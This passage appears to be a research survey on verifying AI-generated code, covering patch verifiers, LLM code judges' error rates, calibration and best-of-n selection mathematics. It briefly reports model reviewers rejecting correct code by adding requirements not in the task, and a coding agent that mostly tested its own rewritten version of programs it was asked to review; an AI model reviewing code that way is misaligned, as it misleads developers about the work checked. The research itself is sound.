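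The hybrid keeps only the patches with the highest model scores, then ranks them by model score plus number of passed tests. Because the model score lies between 0 and 1 and each passed test adds a full point, the model score only decides between remaining patches that pass the same number of tests. The hybrid solved 51.0% of tasks, and coverage was 64.4%. This left a selection gap of 13.4 points, compared with about 21 for either verifier alone.

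A larger training set can improve a verifier considerably. For *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected more than 400,000 trajectories from agents running several models, and kept about 100,000 usable ones. They labelled each trajectory by running the tests that a correct patch should pass. They also dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since the tests for those tasks might reject correct patches. This filter removes some of the tests with that flaw, but it doesn't address tests that accept wrong patches, so the verifier may learn to accept wrong patches too.

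SWE-RM uses the same yes-or-no formula as the model in Jain and colleagues' study. Choosing from 32 attempts per task, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an open coding model, from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. An older verifier, SWE-Gym, reached 51.2% and 65.4% on the same attempts, slightly worse than making a single attempt. SWE-RM did better partly because it can read much longer trajectories. In a separate comparison, Shum and colleagues found that a verifier limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while one that accepted 256,000 could score them all. Success after selection was 67.4% with the shorter limit and 74.4% with the longer one.

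Shum and colleagues also report two measures of the scores themselves. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Calibration* is how well the scores match actual success rates. If patches with scores around 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, the verifier is overconfident. To measure this, the researchers sort trajectories into ten bins by score and compute

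expected calibration error = the average over bins of |share correct − mean score|, weighted by the number of trajectories in each bin

For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.051. SWE-Gym's AUC was almost the same, at 0.776, but its calibration error was 0.223.

The similar AUCs are surprising because SWE-RM was nearly 11 points better at choosing patches. A likely explanation is that Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all the tasks together. A verifier can do well on that measure by giving high scores to patches for easy tasks and low scores to patches for hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two patches for the same bug. Calibration matters when a system has to decide whether even the best patch is good enough to accept, or when developers use the scores as training rewards, but it doesn't directly affect which patch is chosen either.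 Shum and colleagues used two verifiers with almost equal selection gains, 4.7 and 4.5 points, as training rewards. The agent improved steadily with one verifier, but training collapsed with the other.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a simulated test run. Its verifier reasons through what the tests would do, writes a test report and ends with a verdict of 1 or 0. The system collects three verdicts on each patch and returns the patch with the highest average. With eight attempts per task, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two yes-or-no verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%, and Sun and colleagues report that their own verifier came much closer to the limit set by coverage.

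However, according to Sun and colleagues' description, the verifier that simulates the test run is given the human developers' fix and the tests that decide whether a patch counts as correct, neither of which a developer with a new bug has. The 13-point gain shows that a model can partly replace running known tests, which is useful when a project's software is difficult to set up. It doesn't show that the model could choose patches as well without the fix and the tests, and the comparison with the two other verifiers is unfair if they chose without that information.

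*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary selection. It tested four openly available verifiers on 32 attempts per task. The largest agent, with 32 billion parameters, solved 60.1% of tasks with one attempt, and the verifiers raised this to between 63.8% and 64.6%. Coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, was 79.8%, which is 15.2 points above the best verifier's result. For a smaller agent with 7 billion parameters, the best verifiers raised success from 50.0% to 57.9%, with coverage at 76.0%.

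The table gives results in percentages and selection gaps in percentage points. The rows use different tasks, generators and numbers of candidates, so comparing their gaps doesn't show which method is better.

| Scorer | Candidates | One attempt | After selection | Coverage | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRanker, validation tasks | 100 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 100 | 60.4 |
| Generated and existing tests | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 64.4 | 20.7 |
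| Trained yes-or-no model | 26 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 64.4 | 21.6 |
| Hybrid of tests and model | 26 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 13.4 |
| Best of four open verifiers, 32-billion-parameter agent | 32 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | 15.2 |

### Speed against accuracy

A trained scorer reads each program once, however many tests the task has, so it can be much faster than a long test suite. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in exchange for that speed. They trained scorers on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, to widen the difference between the two scores. They then ranked candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The results below are for choosing one program out of 64 with the larger of their two scorers (1.5 billion parameters).

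| Selection rule | Correct (%) | Selection gap (points) | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program text | 2.55 | 18.1 | 64,778 |
| Trained scorer alone | 6.34 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| First ten tests, then most common text | 17.12 | 3.6 | 120.9 |
| First ten tests, then trained scorer | 18.06 | 2.6 | 65.8 |
| Full test suite | 20.69 | 0 | 2.95 |

The full test suite has no selection gap because it also defines which programs are correct. Replacing it with the scorer made checking almost eight times as fast but lost more than two-thirds of the correct answers. Running ten tests first and scoring only the programs that passed was faster and far more accurate than scoring every candidate. On these problems, the ten tests removed at least 90% of the candidates, so few were left to score.

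Most of the accuracy came from the tests. After the ten-test filter, using the scorer raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over choosing the most common text, and it nearly halved the speed. On HumanEval, the scorer lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.1%. The researchers had trained it on competition and mathematics problems, so HumanEval also tested how well it handled unfamiliar tasks.

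The scorer was especially poor at catching mistakes that barely change the text. In Python, a single slash divides and keeps the fraction, while a double slash divides and rounds down. Orlanski and colleagues found that some top-ranked programs used the wrong one. Another common fault, removing items from a list while looping over it, was 22 times as common in highly ranked programs that failed the first test as in correct programs. Starting from 0 instead of the first element is a similarly small change.

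The experiment makes filtering look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the ten tests came from the same suite that graded the final choice. A developer would have to write the tests or have a model generate them, and some of those tests might be wrong. Orlanski and colleagues also tested only single-file programs. In a large project, installing and starting the software can take longer than running a few tests, which would favour a scorer that doesn't need to run anything.

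Even for large projects, though, using more compute on tests can improve results. When Jain and colleagues increased patches per task from 16 to 21, their hybrid's success rate rose from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 patches and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually took much less compute than generating patches.

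## How often is a model's verdict on a program right?

Selection experiments give only indirect evidence of how well a model judges code, because the results also depend on how good the candidates are. Researchers can measure judgment directly by showing a model programs known to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes. They often call a model in this role a "judge" or "reviewer".

### Choosing between two programs

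*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell which of two answers to a coding task is correct. Its 5,352 pairs of answers are based on programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Some pairs consist of two complete programs, others of two repairs to a faulty program or two test cases. Language models wrote the answers, and LiveCodeBench's own tests determined which were correct. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. Guessing would score 50%.

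Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 26 judges, was right 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time. Both are *thinking* models, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Every non-thinking judge scored below 60%, including several trained specifically for judging. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, scored 66%, while two specialised judges almost nine times its size scored 56%.

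Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the correct program 87% of the time when both programs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 69% of the time when both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting affects the judges' choices. Problem difficulty may also matter. A problem yields a pair only if the model writing the code sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so a stronger model's pairs tend to come from harder problems.

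Choosing from a longer list is harder. Jiang and colleagues also took five programs per problem and compared each correct program with all the incorrect ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the correct program in every comparison 82% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the code, but 42% of the time when Gemini had written it.

Judges did worse when they scored each program separately, from 1 to 5, than when they compared two programs side by side, because about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, an open thinking model, gave the correct program a higher score in 46% of pairs, a lower score in 7%, and the same score in 47%. Breaking the ties at random would make it right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together.

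All these judges are out of date by late 2026. The test also cannot measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because the judge only chooses between two programs and never accepts or rejects either one.

### Judging one program against its requirement

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) gave models a prose requirement and one program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Every program was a benchmark's reference solution, so the right answer was always supposed to be yes. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions. When the prompt also asked it to explain any fault and supply a fix, it accepted 11.0%.

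The researchers then tried prompts without the request for a fix. One had the model summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. This raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval to 85.4%. But the study included no wrong programs, so a prompt that made the model accept everything would have scored 100%.

A larger study by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, also included a buggy version of each program. With the short prompt, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 4 of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs and wrongly rejected 43 of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones. Other models changed less. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26% to 34%.

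Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 of these rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that was not in the task.

### The replication

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* Farrag also checked the programs labelled correct and found that 17 reference solutions from HumanEval and 8 from MBPP failed stronger tests. The original study's code for checking MBPP programs defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded.

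Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed this audit and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. The models still rejected some of the remaining programs labeled correct, so Farrag searched for inputs that would show those programs were wrong. The search exposed faults in 79 more programs. One round of checks confirmed 39 of these faults, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had identified the actual defect.

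The table shows how the false rejection rate, in percent, changes with the models and the labels.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected after the further search | 3.7 | 5.9 |

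With the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones. Better models probably account for much of the drop, but Farrag also used different sampling settings and system prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate the models' effect. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Asking for an explanation and fix multiplied false rejections by about 1.4 in both studies, based on the original labels.

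The false acceptance rate was about 1% with either prompt. Suppose a developer submits 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At the corrected rates, a model asked for explanations and fixes would reject nearly all 10 buggy programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong. This prompt causes more false alarms, but the proposed fixes for buggy programs passed the tests 93% of the time.

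Larger models did better. On the audited labels, with the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Letting a model run code did not necessarily improve its verdicts. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review the HumanEval programs. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews where the agent ran commands, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program it was supposed to check.

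### Hardware code, and bugs that models wrote

Farrag's low false acceptance rate was measured mostly on bugs that people had planted in short functions. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested models mostly on mistakes that language models had made. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair consists of a correct module and a buggy one for the same requirement. In 97 pairs the buggy module is a language model's failed attempt, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted the fault. A simulator was used to label each module as correct or buggy. The models were given one module at a time and could not run it.

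The table shows 7 of the 12 models, with all figures in percent. The last column is the share of pairs in which the model judged both modules correctly.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 93.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 69.3 |
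| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. False rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%, though the highest was GPT-4.1's, and that model was more than a year old by then. The prompt's instruction not to assume that code with valid syntax works may have contributed to the false rejections. The modules are short (6 to 134 lines), and most come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training.

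Mahmud tested whether planted bugs are easier to catch by comparing real bugs in 42 of the designs with planted ones, each made by changing a single operation or value in the correct module. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. A false acceptance rate measured on planted bugs may therefore be too low for code that a model wrote.

Labeling errors affected the results here too. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "buggy" module had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs had accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs.

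### Reasons before or after the verdict

In Jin and Chen's studies, models were worse at judging code when asked for reasons, although reasoning generally helps. This may be partly because the longer prompt asks for a yes or no first, then an explanation, then a fix. Unless the model reasons privately before it answers, it gives its verdict before analysing the code.

Mahmud tested the order of verdict and explanation separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Asking for a step-by-step analysis after the verdict lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Moving the short explanation ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by eight points, and asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised it by 13. With the verdict first, Gemma 4 called one module correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function.

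The gain came partly from trading false rejections for false acceptances. When the analysis came first, GPT-4.1 mini's false rejection rate fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. That helps a developer who wants fewer false alarms, but someone who is filtering a large pool of candidates and can tolerate losing a few correct ones might prefer the stricter version. Gemma 4 made fewer false rejections without missing more bugs. Results changed little for Claude Haiku 5.5 and the other models that already reason at length.

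Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts per module and took each model's majority verdict, which left accuracy the same or slightly lower. About 93% of modules received five identical verdicts, so most errors recurred each time and voting could not remove them.

### Position and other surface effects

In CodeJudgeBench, accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second answer, while Qwen3-32B's preference varied by task type.

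Presentation order affects newer models' choices less, at least when the modules are short. When Mahmud showed models each pair of modules in both orders, Llama 3.3 70B switched its choice on 20 of the 114 pairs, usually favouring whichever module came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro never switched and picked the correct module for 98% of pairs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each switched on one pair.

The order in which a judge sees two answers may matter more when the better answer is a matter of opinion. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 judges predicted which of two pieces of code a developer preferred. General-purpose models were 8 to 24 points less accurate across all pairs than on the pairs where they kept their choice after the order was swapped. In chat-based coding, judges also favoured longer explanations than developers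 did. These results concern developers' preferences, and developers can prefer code that is wrong.

Comments about a program can sway the model judging it, even when the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of developers preferred the first answer's style or that the first answer came from a well-known model. Accuracy rose when a note favoured the correct answer and fell when it favoured the wrong one. A note about rich formatting and trivia affected their GPT-based judge most, cutting its accuracy at choosing between test cases from 77.5% to 62.5%. The other two judges were open models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters, so the study is better evidence that this weakness exists than of how large it is in current models.

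The text around a program can mislead a judge into accepting wrong code, but it can also help the judge understand the program. Jiang and colleagues found that removing comments from the code lowered accuracy by about one point on average, and that giving judges the full response containing the program raised it by about one. Presenting a pair of programs in both orders exposes a position effect, but there is no equally simple check for a misleading comment.

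### Predicting what a formal verifier would find

A formal verifier could check a model's verdicts more rigorously than a test suite can. Researchers would show a model some code and its contract, ask whether the code meets the contract, and compare the answer with a proof or a counterexample. Such studies with verifiers like Dafny or Verus appear to be rare, though two studies have a similar design.

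*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a C program finishes on every possible input, which is the part of total correctness that a Hoare triple leaves out. The study used 2,328 tasks from an international competition for verification tools, whose organisers publish the expected answers. GPT-5 did about as well as the top tools. The paper's figures imply that GPT-5 failed to flag about 2% of the programs that can run for ever and wrongly flagged about 2% of those that always finish, though the paper doesn't report these two error rates separately.

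The models were much worse at supporting their answers. When a model said that a program could run for ever, it also had to describe an endless run in a form that a verification tool could check. When GPT-5's verdict was right, the tool confirmed its description only 41% of the time. Program length probably explains part of this. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid description 80% of the time. When it could instead state which inputs cause the endless run, it gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time.

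Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025), in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, studied smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged whether these programs had properties such as never promising users more money than the program holds. The researchers stated the properties in prose and worked out the right answers themselves, so this was not a test against a formal verifier's verdicts. On 667 tasks, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 92%. F1 combines two quantities, precision P (the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of true positives that it finds):

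F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5 rarely accepted a false property. It also scored higher than two formal tools, SolCMC and the Certora Prover, on the properties that each tool could express. Both tools simplify how the blockchain works, and earlier research had found that both sometimes report a false property as proved, so their verdicts would have been an imperfect reference for grading the model. *Neuroforger (2026)* describes how to turn a predicted violation into a test that demonstrates it, which avoids relying on the model's verdict.

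### What calibration adds to accuracy

Gemma 4 judged 79% of Mahmud's 228 modules correctly but reported full confidence on 224 of them, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the wrong verdicts. If its confidence had been well calibrated, an engineer could have sent the modules with low confidence to a simulator and accepted the model's verdicts on the rest.

One measure of calibration is the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4.1 was overconfident by 25.5 percentage points, Llama 3.3 70B by 32.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0. Claude Haiku 5.5 was underconfident by 7.2 points. Models that reasoned at length were generally better calibrated than those that gave short answers.

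Agreement between models can also indicate how much to trust a verdict. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 modules and were right about 217 of them. An engineer who trusted those verdicts would have had to simulate only the other nine modules.

Good calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to real work, because half of the benchmark's programs may be buggy, while far fewer are in practice. GPT-5.4 caught 96.5% of the buggy Verilog modules and wrongly rejected 28.9% of the correct ones. With equal numbers of buggy and correct modules, 77% of its rejections were right. If only one module in ten were buggy and its error rates stayed the same, only 27% of its rejections would be right. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share of correct rejections would fall from 98% to 86%.

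## How does reliability change as more candidates are drawn?

A developer usually draws many candidates because most of them will be wrong. Even a checker with a low false acceptance rate can then accept more wrong programs than right ones.

The case for drawing many candidates rests largely on *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, code and formal proof. According to Iyengar's summary, coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude, while majority voting and reward models levelled off well below it.

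### The success formula

Suppose a system draws n candidates for one task and returns one at random from those that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Let p be the *solve rate*, the probability that a candidate is correct. Let t be the *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

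a = tp

and the probability that the verifier accepts it, whether right or wrong, is

s = a + f(1 − p)

The verifier accepts at least one of the n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepts. The user therefore receives a correct program with probability

S_n = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar proves this formula, along with a version for candidates from several models, assuming that candidates for the same task are independent. As n grows, S_n approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*. Drawing more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but doesn't make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

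A verifier that accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones has a ceiling of about 0.885 on a task with p = 0.3, where a is 0.27 and s is 0.305. On a task with p = 0.01, a is 0.009 and s is 0.0585, so the ceiling is about 0.15. The table gives S_n in percent for this verifier on both tasks, and for a verifier that accepts no wrong programs.

| Candidates | p = 0.3, f = 0.05 | p = 0.3, f = 0 | p = 0.01, f = 0.05 | p = 0.01, f = 0 |
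|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 10.8 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 59.5 |
| 500 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 98.9 |

When f is 0, a equals s and the ceiling is 1. False rejections then only mean that the system has to draw more candidates. A formal verifier comes close to this case if "correct" means satisfying the contract.

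The table does not show whether the system fails by returning a wrong program or by returning nothing. With one candidate on the harder task, it returns a wrong program 5% of the time and nothing 94% of the time. With 100 candidates, it almost always returns a program, but it returns a wrong one 84% of the time.

### Why hard tasks suffer most

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

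odds that an accepted program is correct = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 18. This raises the probability that it is correct from 30% to about 89% on the easier task, but only from 1% to about 15% on the harder one. Most programs this verifier accepts are wrong when p is below about 5%. To reach a 90% ceiling at p = 0.01, f would have to fall to about 0.001.

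On a benchmark with both easy and hard tasks, the share of returned programs that are wrong grows with n, even though the precision on each task stays the same. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.01. With one candidate per task, about 23% of returned programs are wrong, because the system returns few programs for hard tasks. With 100 candidates per task, it returns a program for nearly every task, and 48% are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that took more samples to produce one.

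*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how verifier errors affect accuracy on 512 school mathematics questions with 32 answers each. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect verifier raised this to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%.

### What happens when weak tests select the program

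Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full statement of this limit for generated code in *Inference Scaling FLaws*. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as the standard of correctness. For each model, they collected at least 50 programs per task and calculated how often a program that passed the original tests also passed the larger suite. This rate is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts.

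Weaker models had lower accuracy limits, because more of their passing programs were wrong. For many of them, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no number of extra attempts would let them match it. The pattern came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in this analysis, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of between 0 and 8, and a task with no passing program a value of 0. Even when they ignored the cost of generating programs, the best limit at a penalty of 4 was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The best number varied considerably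 between models, especially at low penalties, and the researchers could not explain why.

The paper's appendix gives a simple model of why the best number of attempts is so small. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of HumanEval+ tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so they reject about 10% of attempts at easy tasks and 65% of attempts at hard ones. After a single rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. Another attempt at a hard task has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the harm from accepting a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the best limit is two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the best limit is one.

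The models in this study are old. HumanEval's original tests are also unusually thin, and better tests would raise the limits. The experiment assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, but model-written tests often do.

### Stronger models fool the same tests more often

In 2026 Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that the false acceptance rate rises with the ability of the model writing the code. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between single-attempt accuracy and false acceptance rate was 0.97. The pattern was the same on MBPP and CodeContests.

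Iyengar describes this as a replication, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models, while Iyengar reported the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept, which is higher for strong ones. Both can be true because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to detect but far fewer. If GPT-4o solved 90% of tasks and Vicuna 10%, and the tests accepted every correct program, then at Iyengar's rates about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

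The effect has a different cause when the verifier gives scores. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers to mathematics problems from a large and a small Llama model. When both Llama models had the same passing score, the larger one's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite, which has no passing score. With either kind of verifier, a developer who switches to a new code-writing model has to measure f again.

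### Choosing the highest score

The success formula assumes that the system picks randomly among accepted candidates. If it returns the highest-scoring candidate instead, its accuracy can eventually fall as n grows.

Suppose that, on the earlier task with p = 0.3, a scorer gives 8 out of 10 to 90% of correct programs and 3 to the rest. It gives 3 to 95% of wrong programs and 10 to the other 5%. If the passing score is 8, this scorer has the same t and f as the verifier in the worked example. A random choice among programs that pass would approach 88.5% accuracy as more candidates are drawn. Choosing the highest score is correct 30% of the time with one candidate, 68% with five and about 70% with seven. Accuracy falls to 49% with 20 candidates and to 3% with 100, because a pool that large almost certainly contains a wrong program that scored 10.

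In general, the accuracy of top-score selection depends on how many of the highest-scoring programs are correct. If g_c(y) and g_w(y) are the probability densities of score y among correct and wrong programs, the probability that a program with score y is correct is

p × g_c(y) / (p × g_c(y) + (1 − p) × g_w(y))

As n grows, the best score in the pool moves towards the top of the scale. Iyengar proves that accuracy then approaches the limit of this expression at the top of the scale, if that limit exists. The limit can be above or below a/s. Accuracy would approach 100% for a scorer that gives its highest scores only to correct programs.

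Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when accuracy falls if both sets of scores follow bell curves. Let correct answers have mean score m_c and standard deviation d_c, and wrong answers m_w and d_w. Accuracy rises at first and later falls if m_c > m_w and d_w > d_c, meaning that wrong answers score lower on average but vary more. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

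n* = exp((m_c − m_w)² / (2(d_w − d_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the recommended number of candidates, n*, is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, n* is about 268,000. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to the *Large Language Monkeys* answers to see whether real scores behave this way. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As n grew, accuracy often improved slowly, flattened or fell, even while coverage rose quickly. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops drawing candidates at that number. With the reward model that showed the problem most often, the rule improved accuracy on tasks where extra candidates did harm, and saved a good deal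 of computing.

Most of the curves Yano and colleagues show are for mathematics problems. For code, Iyengar examined SWE-bench Verified patches that a trained model had scored. With between 2 and 16 attempts per bug, returning the top-scoring patch did better than choosing at random among patches above a passing score, for every passing score tried. The decline that Yano and colleagues describe may start beyond 16 attempts, or it may not happen with that scorer.

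### How strict should the verifier be?

When a verifier gives scores, t and f depend on the passing score, and raising it lowers both. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots t against f for all passing scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy on a given task depends only on this curve and the solve rate.

A system can select the top-scoring candidate from a batch, or it can keep drawing candidates until one reaches the passing score. The second procedure takes 1/s draws on average and has accuracy a/s, where s is the chance that a candidate passes and a is the chance that it is correct and passes. On the task with p = 0.01, if the verifier passes 90% of correct candidates (t = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), the system needs about 17 draws and the candidate it accepts is correct 15% of the time. If a higher passing score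 lowered t to 0.3 and f to 0.001, the system would need about 250 draws, but the accepted candidate would be correct 75% of the time. Drawing more candidates can therefore improve accuracy if the developer also raises the passing score.

How far this can go depends on the start of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at zero with slope k, accuracy approaches

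kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 100 and p = 0.01, the limit is about 50%. Dorner and colleagues show that top-score selection approaches the same limit but needs more compute to reach a given accuracy.

The gains from the first few extra candidates depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost everything. Two verifiers can therefore perform identically at small n and very differently at large n. Dorner and colleagues prove that one generally can't tell from results at small n whether accuracy will plateau or eventually become perfect. On a school mathematics question, they observed two verifiers that performed alike at first and then diverged.

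Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, describe the verifier by the difference t − f, known as Youden's index. When nothing restricts how strongly the system may filter the generator's output, their result for this procedure becomes

share of returned programs that are wrong = (1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)(t − f))

The right-hand side simplifies to 1 − a/s, so this is the precision ceiling in another form. The index alone is a poor guide to strictness because s changes too. In the example above, the stricter setting is far more accurate, even though its index is 0.299, compared with 0.85 for the looser one.

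### Spending a fixed budget

Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT to help developers with limited computing power decide how many candidates to draw, from which models, and how strictly to filter them. SPLIT uses a small trial with known right answers, typically 8 to 64 candidates per task, to estimate how p, t and f vary across tasks. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each possible plan, and picks the best.

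On tasks outside the trial, SPLIT's best versions came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, with only one attempt, discarding every SWE-bench patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the system had no others to return. SPLIT used no filter with one attempt, a lenient one with two and a stricter one with four or more.

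SPLIT's advantage varied. On CodeContests, where real tests chose the programs, it was 0.6 points below the best plan, and using the strongest model was 0.9 below. That 0.3-point difference could be due to chance. The success formula also ignores duplicate or near-duplicate candidates for the same task. The trial has to resemble the real work, because in one test, forecasts from a small trial of older coding agents badly underestimated what newer ones could do.

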